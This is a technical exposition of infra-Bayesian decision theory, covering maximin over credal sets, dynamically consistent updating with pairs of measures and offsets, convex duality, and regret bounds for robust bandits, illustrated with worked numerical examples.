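Shah raised a case in which an agent vaguely suspects that certain bits are slightly more likely to be 1 than 0. A cautious person might place a small bet on 1. According to Kosoy, an agent with a single credal set and a reward linear in money does best by betting either as much as it can or nothing. With several laws, the agent can bet occasionally and stop if it keeps losing. This lets it exploit any real pattern while losing little if there is none.

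Kosoy has also considered whether learnability could single out the worst-case rule. Some natural classes of laws are learnable if the agent judges each law by its worst case, or by a fixed mixture of its worst and best cases. They are also learnable under any rule for which adding possibilities to a law never lowers its value, but such a rule in effect assumes that the environment cooperates. Some other rules fail, including some that add up the worst cases of two reward functions. Kosoy left open whether any other learnable rules exist. If none do, that would be a new kind of argument for maximin, since the classical foundations of decision theory don't involve learning.

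### Rewriting other rules as maximin

Kosoy also defends maximin by arguing that it is more general than it looks. Minimax regret, for instance, reduces to maximin if the hypotheses may depend on the utility function, which specifies what the agent wants. The idea is to give each hypothesis a bonus that cancels out differences in how much reward was available. In the example, we can add $1-V^*_\Lambda$ to every reward, which is 0.4 under law 1 and 0.8 under law 2. The worst cases for a become 0.9 and 1, and those for b become 1 and 0.85. Maximin over both laws now picks a, as minimax regret does. (The theory has a use for such added constants anyway, because an agent needs them to update consistently.)

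A similar construction uses maximin to reproduce the Hurwicz rule, which gives the worst case a weight of $t$ and the best case a weight of $1-t$. In the combined credal set, action a's probability of success is between 0.44 and 0.78. With $t=1/2$, its score is 0.61, which beats b's 0.49. Kosoy's method moves every distribution in the set part of the way towards the one that is best for the chosen action. With $t=1/2$, this narrows a's range to 0.61–0.78, and maximin on the smaller set also picks a.

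These reductions show that someone who prefers a less pessimistic rule can still use the mathematics of infra-Bayesianism. They are weaker as arguments for pessimism, because they put the agent's preferences into its hypotheses. A law in the original sense is a claim about the world, which is true if the actual distribution lies in the credal set. After a reduction, the set depends partly on what the agent wants. Shah objected, asking whether some aspect of reality shouldn't determine the set. Kosoy responded by reading a more general hypothesis as a lower bound on expected reward, where the bound varies with the true distribution.

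### Is the agent too pessimistic?

An infra-Bayesian agent considers the worst case that its laws allow, not the worst of everything conceivable. This answers critics who object that an agent planning for the worst would always act as if disaster were about to strike. A person might have a fatal stroke within the next few seconds, for example, but nobody sensible chooses a policy by how it performs in that case. The agent doesn't have to either, because one of its laws can put a low upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this law holds and plan accordingly.

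Suppose a gambler at a row of slot machines knows that a meteor might come through the ceiling. The gambler gives a prior of 0.95 to a law under which the machines work normally and 0.05 to one under which anything could happen. If the worst case under the second law is death whatever the gambler does, that law adds the same amount to the score of every action and so doesn't affect the choice. The gambler therefore plays as if the machines were certain to work normally.

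But some actions might keep a little value even if the meteor hits, such as saying goodbye to one's family. Suppose playing is worth 0.6 if the machines work and 0 if the meteor hits, while saying goodbye is worth 0.1 if the machines work and 0.05 if the meteor hits. With the prior above, playing scores 0.57 and saying goodbye 0.0975, so the gambler plays. If a single law allowed both possibilities, the worst case would be 0 for playing and 0.05 for saying goodbye, so the gambler would say goodbye. The objection therefore holds only for an agent that doesn't assign the meteor a probability, not for one that gives the meteor law a small prior.

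Aryal and colleagues measured the losses this difference can cause. Their agents chose between two arms with success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to its world being safe or risky and always chose the arm with the highest expected reward, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigned no such probabilities.

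| Share of risky worlds | Bayesian's prior for a risky world | Median regret, Bayesian | Median regret, infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

Pessimism helped greatly when the Bayesian's prior was badly wrong and made no difference when most worlds were risky and the Bayesian knew it. In mostly safe worlds, it led to high regret. Each choice of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent chose it 99 times.

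The designers chose how this agent treated the two kinds of world; the infra-Bayesian decision rule didn't dictate it. If they had made "safe" and "risky" two separate laws with prior weights, the agent would have been identical to the Bayesian one, because each kind of world had ordinary probabilities inside it. How pessimistic an infra-Bayesian agent is therefore depends mostly on which questions its designers leave without probabilities. Leaving too many open is a danger, because extreme pessimism can do more harm than good, as it did in a 2003 experiment by Gaskett that Cohen and Hutter cite.

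### Why laws have probabilities at all

The opposite complaint is that the theory isn't pessimistic enough. If the agent can't assign probabilities within a law, it seems odd that it can assign them to the laws themselves, especially when it uses laws because it doubts that any complete description is right.

Kosoy starts from an ideal prior over complete descriptions of the world, with more weight on simpler ones. No real agent could compute with this prior, but one can replace each description with a law that is simple enough to use and holds whenever the description is true. Giving each law the weight of the description it replaces produces a prior over laws. Even if the true description is far too complex for the agent, one of the laws may still capture something useful about it.

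On this account, a law's weight isn't simply the probability that the law is true. The weights must add up to 1, but the probabilities could add up to more than 1 because more than one law can be true at once. For example, "all even-numbered bits are zero" and "all bits are zero" are both true if every bit is zero.

Kosoy's other reading avoids this problem by treating the prior as a way to divide up regret, much like the budget reading of the prior in exponential weights. Complex laws usually take longer to learn, so it is reasonable to give them smaller weights, which allow more regret under them. One can also avoid priors on laws by requiring low maximin regret under every law in a class. Kosoy and Appel prove bounds of this kind in their papers on robust bandits.

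Decision theorists had already justified using probabilities at one level and none at the next. *Decision Making with Belief Functions*, an older paper with almost the same title as the 2018 review, separates information that has probabilities from information that doesn't, and assumes complete ignorance about the latter. Under Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, a choice between two options shouldn't depend on events in which both have the same outcome. The paper weakens this principle by requiring it only for events that have probabilities. An infra-Bayesian agent satisfies a similar condition across its laws, which is why the gambler can ignore a law under which every action ends in death.

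## How does an infra-Bayesian agent update on evidence?

An infra-Bayesian agent could choose a complete policy at the start and follow it without ever updating. But a policy has to cover every possible history, and there are far too many to work through in advance. In practice the agent needs to wait for the evidence, and then it should take the action that the best initial policy would have specified. An agent that always does this is dynamically consistent. Updating by Bayes' rule keeps a Bayesian agent dynamically consistent, but an agent with a credal set can lose this property if it applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately.

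### How conditioning can overturn a plan

Suppose a machine has a warning light. If the light stays off, the machine finishes its batch and the reward is 1. If the light comes on, the operator can stop early for a sure reward of 0.4, or restart the machine, which either saves the batch (reward 1) or ruins it (reward 0). The operator's credal set consists of two distributions and their mixtures, but the mixtures don't affect the worst case.

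| Distribution | Probability that the light comes on | Probability that a restart then works |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Before the machine starts, the two possible plans have these expected rewards:

| Plan if the light comes on | Under A | Under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.991 | 0.9 |
| Stop | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.994 | 0.7 |

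The best plan is to restart. When the light comes on, the operator conditions A and B on it. Restarting is then worth 0.8 under A and 0.1 under B, so its worst case is 0.1. Stopping is worth 0.4 under both, so the operator stops. Before the light came on, the same operator would have given up any amount below 0.2 to have the stop button disconnected.

The reversal happens because conditioning divides by the probability of the evidence. This multiplies the weight of what happens after the light comes on by 2 under A and by 100 under B. B's poor success rate hardly mattered at first, because the light rarely comes on under B. After conditioning, that success rate determines the choice, even though the light was 50 times less likely under B than under A. A Bayesian with equal priors on A and B would give B a posterior probability of about 0.02 and restart.

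### Keeping the value of the other branches

Skipping the division alone doesn't change the operator's decision. Each distribution becomes an unnormalized measure, whose weights add up to the probability it assigned to the evidence. Restarting then scores 0.4 under A and 0.001 under B, while stopping scores 0.2 and 0.004. B still determines the worst case, so the operator still stops. These scores leave out the reward expected under B in the far more likely case that the light stayed off.

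Appel and Kosoy's agent therefore keeps a set of pairs $(m,b)$. Here $m$ is an unnormalized measure over the histories that are still possible, and $b$ is the expected reward secured in the branches that did not occur. An ordinary distribution $\mu$ starts as the pair $(\mu,0)$. Let $g$ be the reward that the agent's policy earns in the branches where the evidence doesn't occur. When the evidence arrives, the agent updates every pair in two steps:

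1. It removes from $m$ the histories that the evidence rules out, without rescaling the rest.
2. It adds to $b$ the reward $g$ on the removed histories, weighted by $m$.

It then scores each way of continuing, with reward $f$, by the worst case

$$\min_{(m,b)}\;\big\{m(f)+b\big\},$$

where $m(f)$ is the sum of $f$ over the remaining histories, weighted by $m$. In the example, $b$ is 0.5 for A and 0.99 for B. Restarting scores $0.4+0.5=0.9$ under A and $0.001+0.99=0.991$ under B. Stopping scores $0.7$ and $0.994$. These are the numbers from before the light came on, so the operator restarts as planned.

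The plan survives for any set of pairs and any evidence. If $m_1$ is the part of $m$ that fits the evidence and $m_0$ is the part that doesn't, the score after the update is the worst case of

$$m_1(f)+\big(b+m_0(g)\big).$$

This is how the agent, before seeing the evidence, scored the complete policy that earns $f$ if the evidence occurs and $g$ if it doesn't. Updating therefore cannot change the agent's ranking of continuations.

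The agent can still normalize afterwards, so that a reward of 0 in every remaining history is worth 0 and a reward of 1 is worth 1. In the example, it subtracts 0.5 from each $b$ and then doubles everything. This applies the same increasing linear function to every score, so it doesn't affect any choice. A becomes an ordinary conditional distribution with $b=0$, under which a restart works with probability 0.8. B has a total weight of 0.02 and $b=0.98$. For any rewards between 0 and 1, B's score is at least as high as A's, so the operator can delete B.

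The number that the agent divides by, here 0.5, is the difference between the value of earning 1 after the evidence and the value of earning 0. For a single distribution, this number equals the probability of the evidence, and the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. An agent with several laws multiplies each law's prior weight by this number, as a Bayesian would multiply by the likelihood. Suppose the operator had a second law, with equal prior weight and a single distribution under which the light comes on with probability 0.1. The weights would change from 0.5 each to 5/6 for the first law and 1/6 for the second. If the number is zero for some law, that law drops out, as the meteor law did for the gambler.

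The update is also practical for small problems. It is linear in $(m,b)$, so it maps straight lines to straight lines and creates no new corners in the set. Aryal and colleagues' agent therefore stores and updates only the corner points that can determine a worst case.

### The price of consistency

Because $b$ contains rewards, the agent must know its utility function and its policy in the other branches to update. A Bayesian can ignore both, because $g$ adds the same constant to every option when there is only one distribution.

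Now suppose the reward is 0 instead of 1 when the light stays off. Then $b$ is 0 for both distributions. The worst case is 0.001 for restarting and 0.004 for stopping, so the operator plans to stop and does stop. Changing the reward in a branch that didn't occur has changed the choice, even though the credal set, the evidence and the remaining options are the same.

In general, setting $g=0$ gives the most influence to the distributions that made the evidence least likely, because their expected utility is lowest, while setting $g=1$ favours those that made it most likely. Appel and Kosoy therefore consider $g=1$ more sensible for an agent that doesn't care about the other branches.

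An infra-Bayesian agent lets rewards that are no longer available affect its decisions, which may seem irrational. Economists call ignoring such rewards consequentialism, and one reader of the original posts asked why the agent should defer to its past self. Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, since priors are subjective too. Deferring also makes practical sense for a learning algorithm, because its regret guarantees are defined from the standpoint of the prior, and an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with that standpoint. Kosoy accepts that an agent may sometimes have reason to trust its later judgement more, for example after running new computations.

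### Rectangular sets and dilation

The standard alternative in economics keeps consequentialism and restricts the credal sets. Epstein and Schneider (2003) proved that an agent who evaluates options by their worst case at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if its set of priors is rectangular and it applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately. A set is rectangular if combining any member's probability for the evidence with the conditional distributions of any other members always produces a member of the set.

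The operator's set is not rectangular. To make it rectangular, we would have to add a distribution under which the light comes on with probability 0.5, as in A, but a restart works with probability only 0.1, as in B. Restarting would then guarantee only $0.5+0.5\times0.1=0.55$, compared with 0.7 for stopping, so the operator would plan to stop and would follow that plan.

This agent is consistent, but if A, B and their mixtures are the only possibilities, it gives up a guarantee of 0.9 for one of 0.7. Making the set rectangular discards the useful information that a restart usually works if the light comes on often. This is reasonable when the uncertainties at different stages are unrelated, but otherwise it wastes information. Rectangularity also depends on the order in which the agent expects to receive information, so a set that is rectangular for one sequence of observations may not be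 for another.

Applying Bayes' rule to each distribution can also cause dilation, where an agent becomes less certain whatever evidence it sees. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin that lands heads with an unknown probability $q$ between 0 and 1. The agent can bet that the fair coin landed heads, for a reward of 1 if it is right, or take a guaranteed 0.4. The bet's expected reward is 0.5.

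Before choosing, the agent learns whether the two coins match. If they do, the fair coin landed heads with probability $q$, and if they don't, with probability $1-q$. Either probability could be 0, so the agent takes the 0.4 whether or not the coins match, although it would have done better to ignore the information.

An infra-Bayesian agent that plans to bet whatever it hears does not have this problem. If it learns that the coins match, each $q$ has $b=(1-q)/2$, the expected reward from betting if they differ. Betting now adds $q/2$, for a total of 0.5 whatever $q$ is. Taking the sure reward adds only 0.2, because the coins match with probability 1/2, and the total could be as low as 0.2. The agent therefore bets. It needs $b$ here even though the evidence has the same probability under every $q$ and so doesn't favour any of them.

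### Every set of pairs is a way of valuing rewards

Two different sets of pairs can lead to the same decisions, as the operator's set did with and without B. All that matters for decisions is the value that a set gives to each possible reward function $f$:

$$h(f)=\min_{(m,b)}\;\big\{m(f)+b\big\}.$$

For each pair $(m, b)$, $m(f)+b$ is a linear function of $f$ plus a constant, so the minimum over pairs is concave in $f$. Because $m$ has no negative weights, the minimum is also monotone, meaning that raising rewards never lowers it.

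Appel and Kosoy proved that the converse holds too. Under some continuity conditions, every concave monotone $h$ comes from a set of pairs. To recover the set, we include every pair that never values a reward function below $h$. This requires $m(f)+b\ge h(f)$ for all $f$, so the smallest $b$ allowed for a given $m$ is

$$\sup_f\;\big\{h(f)-m(f)\big\}.$$

This is the convex conjugate (or Legendre–Fenchel transform) of $-h$, evaluated at $-m$. Geometrically, each pair is a plane above the graph of $h$, and a concave function is determined by the planes above it. The resulting set is closed and convex, and if it contains a pair, it also contains every pair with the same $m$ and a larger $b$. Each $h$ has exactly one such set.

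Familiar kinds of belief correspond to simple properties of $h$:

| Pairs that can determine the worst case | Property of $h$ |
|---|---|
| One probability distribution, $b=0$ | Linear, with $h(1)=1$ |
| A credal set, $b=0$ throughout | $h(c+af)=c+a\,h(f)$ for every constant $c$ and every $a\ge0$ |
| Probability distributions with various $b\ge0$ | $h(c+f)=c+h(f)$ for every constant $c$ |

After an update, a credal set usually no longer fits the second row, which is why the theory needs pairs. By the duality, any concave and monotone way of valuing uncertain rewards that meets the same continuity conditions is worst-case reasoning over some set of pairs. This bears on Shah's complaint that human risk aversion is very different from worst-case reasoning, although the set may reflect the agent's tastes, as in the earlier reductions to maximin.

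Working with $h$ makes many proofs shorter. Appel and Kosoy also used this view to extend the theory to any data type in the programming language Haskell, including the output of a computation that may never finish.

Some theorems about ordinary expectations fail, though. Suppose an agent knows nothing about where a point lies in $[0,1]$, and the reward is 1 everywhere except in a dip that reaches 0. The value is 0, however narrow the dip. If the dip shrinks and slides towards the end of the interval, the reward at each fixed point eventually stays at 1, but the value stays at 0. If the rewards only increase along the sequence, the values do converge to the value of the limiting reward.

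### A penalty for leaving the reference distribution

One case brings back a formula from regularized learning. Let $p$ be a reference distribution, and let the set contain every pair $(q,b)$ in which $q$ is a probability distribution and $b\ge\mathrm{KL}(q,p)/\eta$. For each $q$, the lowest score comes from the smallest $b$, so the definition of $h$ gives

$$h(f)=\min_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[f]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q,p)}{\eta}\Big\}=-\frac1\eta\ln\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-\eta f}\big].$$

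The last step is the Gibbs variational formula, with $f$ in place of the total loss and $p$ in place of the prior. The agent considers every distribution, but those far from $p$ have a large $b$, so they rarely determine the worst case.

For a reward of 1 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, the values are:

| $\eta$ | Probability of heads under the worst $q$ | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
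| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.488 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.069 |

With $\eta=0.1$, the agent prefers the bet to a sure 0.4, and with $\eta=1$ it prefers the sure reward. As $\eta$ goes to zero, the penalty for any departure from $p$ becomes so large that $h(f)$ approaches the ordinary expectation under $p$. As $\eta$ grows, $h(f)$ approaches the lowest reward that has positive probability under $p$. Outcomes with zero probability under $p$ never affect $h(f)$, because any $q$ that gives them positive probability has infinite divergence from $p$.

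This agent also avoids the price of consistency when it compares continuations. If the evidence has probability $P$ under $p$, then the score of continuing with $f$ is

$$-\frac1\eta\ln\Big(P\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-\eta f}\mid\text{evidence}\big]+(1-P)\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-\eta g}\mid\text{no evidence}\big]\Big).$$

The second term is the same for every $f$, so the agent ranks its options as if it had updated $p$ by Bayes' rule and kept the same $\eta$. Economists call this decision rule multiplier preferences, which Hansen and Sargent brought into macroeconomics from robust control.

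Regularized learning and this kind of pessimism share the conjugacy and therefore the formula, but the minimization means something different in each. In Hedge, the learner picks $q$, a distribution over its own actions. Here an imaginary opponent picks $q$, a distribution over outcomes, and the penalty limits how pessimistic the agent is. The agent then chooses the policy whose reward function $f$ has the highest $h(f)$, with no penalty on that choice. A large $\eta$ makes Hedge react quickly to losses but makes this agent cautious. Hedge's regret bound doesn't apply to this agent because it depends on how the learner changes $q$ from round to round.

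## What regret can be guaranteed when hypotheses are sets of distributions?

An infra-Bayesian agent approaches the maximin value of the true law if its class of laws is learnable, but this doesn't determine how fast its regret falls. Most known rates come from robust bandits, where the learner faces the same choice in every round. Regret of order $\sqrt T$ is possible for many classes of hypotheses, as in ordinary bandit problems. But the constants can be very large, and efficient algorithms exist only for a few classes.

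### The robust bandit game

In a robust bandit, a hypothesis $h$ assigns each arm $x$ a credal set $h(x)$ of distributions over outcomes. The learner knows the class of hypotheses but not which one, $h^*$, is true. In each round:

1. The learner picks an arm $x_t$.
2. The environment, which knows the arm and the whole history, picks a distribution from $h^*(x_t)$.
3. The learner observes an outcome $y_t$ from this distribution and receives the reward $r(x_t,y_t)$, where $r$ is a known function.

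We write $V_h$ for the maximin value of $h$, which is the worst expected reward of the arm whose worst case is best.

Regret in this section means maximin regret over the whole game, $T\,V_{h^*}-\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t r(x_t,y_t)\big]$. If every credal set contains a single distribution, the game is an ordinary stochastic bandit. Otherwise, as Kosoy points out, the best arm in hindsight isn't well defined, because the environment picks a distribution only for the arm the learner plays.

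### The traffic lights, with numbers

In Kosoy's simplified city, one road leads from a residential neighbourhood to the beach and another to the cinema. A third road crosses both, with traffic lights at each crossing. If a light is red for $r$ minutes and green for $g$ minutes, a driver meets red with probability $r/(r+g)$ and then waits $r/2$ minutes on average. The average wait is therefore

$$\frac{r^2}{2(r+g)}.$$

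An arm is a choice of durations for both crossings, and the reward is minus the total waiting time. Each hypothesis specifies the expected number of trips from the neighbourhood and the expected number on the third road, both on a scale from 0 to 1, but not the split between beach and cinema.

Suppose these numbers are 0.8 and 0.05, and each light must last between one and three minutes. The best guarantee comes from giving the residents two minutes of green and one of red at both crossings. On average, they then wait 1/6 of a minute on either road, and drivers on the third road wait 2/3 of a minute at each crossing. The total is $0.8/6+0.05\times4/3=0.2$, no matter how the residents split between the two roads.

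Suppose the city changes the cinema crossing to one minute each way. The total becomes 0.179 if all residents drive to the beach and 0.246 if they all drive to the cinema. The new setting is better on some days, but its guarantee is worse.

Stochastic methods fail in this city because the split can vary from day to day, and adversarial methods fail because a small change to the lights can change the split abruptly. If all the residents switch roads once a red light exceeds some length, lengthening it by one second could raise the total from 0.179 to 0.246.

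The learner can still find the two constants. The expected total of beach and cinema trips is 0.8 every day, so the average total over 10,000 days is typically within about 0.01 of 0.8. The learner needs to see the traffic on each road, because if it saw only the total waiting time, it could mistake a change in the split for a change in the number of drivers.

### IUCB: optimism about the hypothesis, pessimism within it

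Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (short for "imprecise upper confidence bound"), keeps a confidence set of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out. It repeats this cycle:

1. It selects the hypothesis in the confidence set with the highest maximin value.
2. It plays that hypothesis's maximin arm until the average outcome $\bar y$ is precise enough to narrow the confidence set substantially in some direction.
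3. It removes the hypotheses that don't fit $\bar y$.

In the city example, suppose the data narrow the value for the neighbourhood's trips to between 0.75 and 0.85, and the value for trips on the third road to between 0.04 and 0.06. The most optimistic hypothesis has the fewest drivers, 0.75 and 0.04. Its best setting gives the residents 2.22 minutes of green light and, under this hypothesis, guarantees a total waiting time of at most 0.178. If the true values are 0.8 and 0.05, the same setting guarantees at most 0.201, close to the best possible guarantee of 0.2.

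Optimism works here for the same reason as in stochastic bandits. While the true hypothesis is in the confidence set, the selected hypothesis has a maximin value of at least $V_{h^*}$. If $\bar y$ fits the selected hypothesis, the learner has earned at least that value and has no regret. If the reward is lower than that value, $\bar y$ must violate the selected hypothesis's constraints, and the learner can discard that hypothesis. In some environments, the learner earns more than $V_{h^*}$ without ever finding out which hypothesis is true, but it has no regret there because regret is measured against $V_{h^*}$.

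The regret bound requires a linear structure. A hypothesis is a vector with $Z$ coordinates, and its credal set for an arm consists of all distributions whose expected outcome satisfies $W$ linear equations. The coefficients are linear in the hypothesis but may depend on the arm in any continuous way. Up to logarithmic factors, and apart from a term that doesn't grow with $T$, the regret is at most of order

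$$\frac{R}{S}\,Z^2\,W^{5/6}\sqrt T.$$

The number of arms doesn't appear, because the learner only ever plays arms that are best under some hypothesis.

The parameter $R$ measures how strongly noise in the average outcome affects the learner's estimate of the hypothesis. After $\tau$ rounds with one arm, the noise is of order $1/\sqrt\tau$, and the resulting uncertainty about the hypothesis is of order $R/\sqrt\tau$.

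The parameter $S$ is the sine of an angle and measures how steeply the solutions of the linear equations cut through the boundary of the outcome set. Suppose the outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and the equations define a line at distance $d$ from its centre. The feasible outcomes are then a chord with half-length $\sqrt{1-d^2}$, which is also the value of $S$. At $d=0$, an error of 0.01 in $d$ changes the half-length by only 0.00005. At $d=0.99$, the half-length is 0.14, and the same error can raise it to 0.20 or reduce it to zero. The learner therefore needs very precise data to know the worst outcome when the line is nearly tangent to the disc.

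The other factors come from counting cycles. Each cycle shrinks the volume of the confidence set by a constant factor, and there are $Z^2$ cycles up to logarithmic factors. Apart from the dependence on $W$, a cycle of length $\tau$ has regret of order $(R/S)Z\sqrt\tau$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square roots of the cycle lengths add up to at most about $Z\sqrt T$, so the total regret is at most about $(R/S)Z^2\sqrt T$, again apart from the dependence on $W$.

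Some dependence on both $R$ and $S$ is unavoidable. Kosoy's thesis gives an example with a huge $R$ in which almost every arm has nearly the same credal set under every hypothesis, and the one good arm is hard to find. When $R$ is of order $T^{3/2}$ in this example, every learner has linear regret. In another example, with arms on a sphere in $D$ dimensions, $S$ is of order $1/T$ and regret is at least of order $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, which is $T^{0.9}$ when $D = 21$.

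As $S$ goes to zero in the second example, the credal sets approach half-spaces, which are defined by an inequality. This is why Kosoy requires equations. A hypothesis such as "the opponent copies the learner's last move with probability at least 0.9" is an inequality, so the theorem for IUCB doesn't cover it directly.

Kosoy also calculates the parameters for an example in which a doctor adjusts a patient's medication each month. Two symptoms follow known formulas with five unknown constants, and a third is unpredictable. With $S=1$, $R\le12$, $Z=10$ and $W=5$, the bound is about $4{,}600\sqrt T$ even without its constants and logarithms, so it is uninformative for the first few million months.

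### Logarithmic regret with a gap

Kosoy's thesis also proves that regret can grow as $\ln T$ if the class has a gap. Consider two hypotheses, $h$ and $h'$, such that $V_{h'}\ge V_h$ and the arm that is best under $h'$ is not optimal under $h$. The gap $g$ is the smallest distance, over all such pairs, between the expected outcomes that $h$ and $h'$ allow for that arm. Whenever an overoptimistic hypothesis leads the learner to a bad arm, the average outcome is therefore off by at least about $g$, and the learner soon notices. Up to lower-order terms and further logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

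$$\frac{R^2\,W^{5/3}\,Z^4}{S^2\,g}\,\ln T.$$

A simple sufficient condition is that, under every hypothesis, the optimal arm's worst expected reward exceeds every suboptimal arm's best expected reward by at least $g$. Two arms don't meet this condition if one has an expected reward of 0.6 and the other's can be anything from 0.5 to 0.9.

### EXP3 on an unknown matrix game

With finitely many arms, the learner can use an adversarial algorithm and ignore the hypotheses. Suppose it repeatedly plays a zero-sum game with $K$ actions against an opponent with $M$ possible moves, and doesn't know the payoffs. Let $V$ be the value of the game, the highest expected payoff that a mixed strategy can guarantee. That mixed strategy would have earned at least $TV$ against any sequence of opposing moves, and the best fixed action would have earned at least as much. EXP3's pseudo-regret bound for payoffs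 in $[0,1]$ therefore gives

$$TV-\mathbb{E}[\text{total payoff}]\;\le\;\sqrt{2TK\ln K}.$$

EXP3's regret bound doesn't depend on the number of opposing moves $M$, because EXP3 doesn't learn the payoff matrix. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband studied an optimistic algorithm that does. For ten actions, ten opposing moves and 10,000 rounds, its regret bound is about 9,700, compared with 679 for EXP3. Kosoy reports that the optimistic algorithm nevertheless did better than EXP3 in many of O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband's experiments.

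IUCB's logarithmic bound could in principle explain such an advantage, since EXP3 has no similar guarantee for these games. But for $K$ actions and $M$ moves, that bound is of order $(KM)^{17/3}(\ln T)/g$. Ignoring constants, even with two actions, two moves and a gap of $g = 0.1$, it is smaller than EXP3's bound only after more than ten billion rounds. The hypotheses are most useful when there are too many arms for EXP3, as with the traffic lights.

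### Measuring distance in one direction

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to arbitrary classes of credal sets. They build on the decision-estimation coefficient, which *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* introduced for ordinary probabilistic models. It measures how much regret a learner must incur in a round where it learns little.

For credal sets, the first difficulty is to say when data contradict a hypothesis. If a learner correctly forecasts heads with probability 0.5, the hypothesis that this probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is also true, although it is vaguer. Appel and Kosoy therefore use an asymmetric distance from one credal set $\Psi$ to another, $\Phi$:

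$$D(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\;\min_{\nu\in\Phi}D(\mu,\nu),\qquad D^2(\mu,\nu)=1-\sum_y\sqrt{\mu(y)\,\nu(y)}.$$

Here $D(\mu,\nu)$ is the Hellinger distance between the distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$. The asymmetric distance is zero whenever $\Phi$ contains $\Psi$. In the coin example, the distance from the forecast to the interval is zero, and the distance from the interval to the forecast is 0.07.

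Now let $\bar M$ be a forecast that gives each arm a distribution over outcomes, and let $\bar v(x)$ be the resulting expected reward. The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\bar M)=\min_p\max_\mu\;\sum_h\mu(h)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[V_h-\bar v(x)\big]$$

subject to

$$\sum_h\mu(h)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[D^2(\bar M(x)\to h(x))\big]\le\varepsilon^2.$$

The learner picks the distribution $p$ over arms. An imaginary opponent then puts weights $\mu(h)$, adding up to at most 1, on hypotheses that are nearly consistent with the forecast on the arms in $p$. The coefficient is small if the learner can choose $p$ so that every hypothesis either guarantees little more than the forecast reward or is easy to test.

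It is "fuzzy" because it has no sharp cutoff. If a hypothesis has a promised reward 0.3 above the forecast reward and an average squared distance of $2\varepsilon^2$, the opponent can give it a weight of at most 1/2, so it contributes at most 0.15. With a sharp cutoff, Appel and Kosoy could not prove any guarantee for hypotheses too far from the forecast.

Their learner obtains a forecast from an estimator in each round, draws its arm from the minimizing $p$, and discards hypotheses once their accumulated distance from the forecasts is too large. Let $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ be the coefficient for the worst possible forecast. The regret is then at most

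$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

This bound depends on two limits on estimation error, each of which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The inaccuracy $\beta$ bounds the total squared distance from the forecasts to any true hypothesis. The optimism $\alpha$ bounds the total amount by which the forecasts overestimate the expected reward.

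A forecast that fits a credal set can still be very optimistic, whereas an accurate forecast from an ordinary model cannot. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees at least 0.7 from an arm, the arm yields 0.8, and the estimator keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast fits the hypothesis perfectly but is 0.1 too high in every round.

Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound on regret, but it is weaker than its counterpart for ordinary models. Ignoring estimation errors and logarithms, the bounds compare as follows:

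| Coefficient shrinks as | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | does not apply |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

The lower bound implies that no learner can achieve regret of order $T^q$ for any $q<1$ if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, regret of order $T^q$ is possible for some $q<1$, provided an estimator with slowly growing errors exists.

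### Forecasting with a betting market

For finitely many hypotheses and outcomes, Appel and Kosoy construct such an estimator, the robust universal estimator. It works like a betting market whose odds are the forecast. The prior is the bettors' initial wealth, which adds up to 1. A pessimistic bettor starts with half of it, and one bettor for each hypothesis in the class $\mathcal H$ starts with $1/(2|\mathcal H|)$. (A further bettor with negligible wealth prevents division by zero.)

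Suppose the market forecasts the distribution $\bar\mu$ for the chosen arm. The bettor for hypothesis $h$ bets according to $\mu_h$, the distribution in its credal set closest to $\bar\mu$. When outcome $y$ occurs, its wealth changes to

$$w_{t+1}(h)=w_t(h)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mu_h(y)}{\bar\mu(y)}}+D^2(\bar\mu,\mu_h)\right).$$

This is a fair bet at the market's odds. Under $\bar\mu$, the square root averages $1-D^2(\bar\mu,\mu_h)$, so the whole factor averages 1.

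For example, suppose the market forecasts heads with probability 0.5 and a hypothesis requires at least 0.7. Its bettor uses 0.7, and its wealth is multiplied by 1.20 after heads and by 0.80 after tails. The average factor is 1.08 if the true probability is 0.7 and 1.16 if it is 0.9. A bettor whose hypothesis allows any probability from 0.4 to 0.6 agrees with the market, so its wealth stays the same.

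The estimator computes the forecast by solving a convex minimization problem, which ensures that total wealth is 1 after every possible outcome. No bettor can then keep winning forever, which limits the total error.

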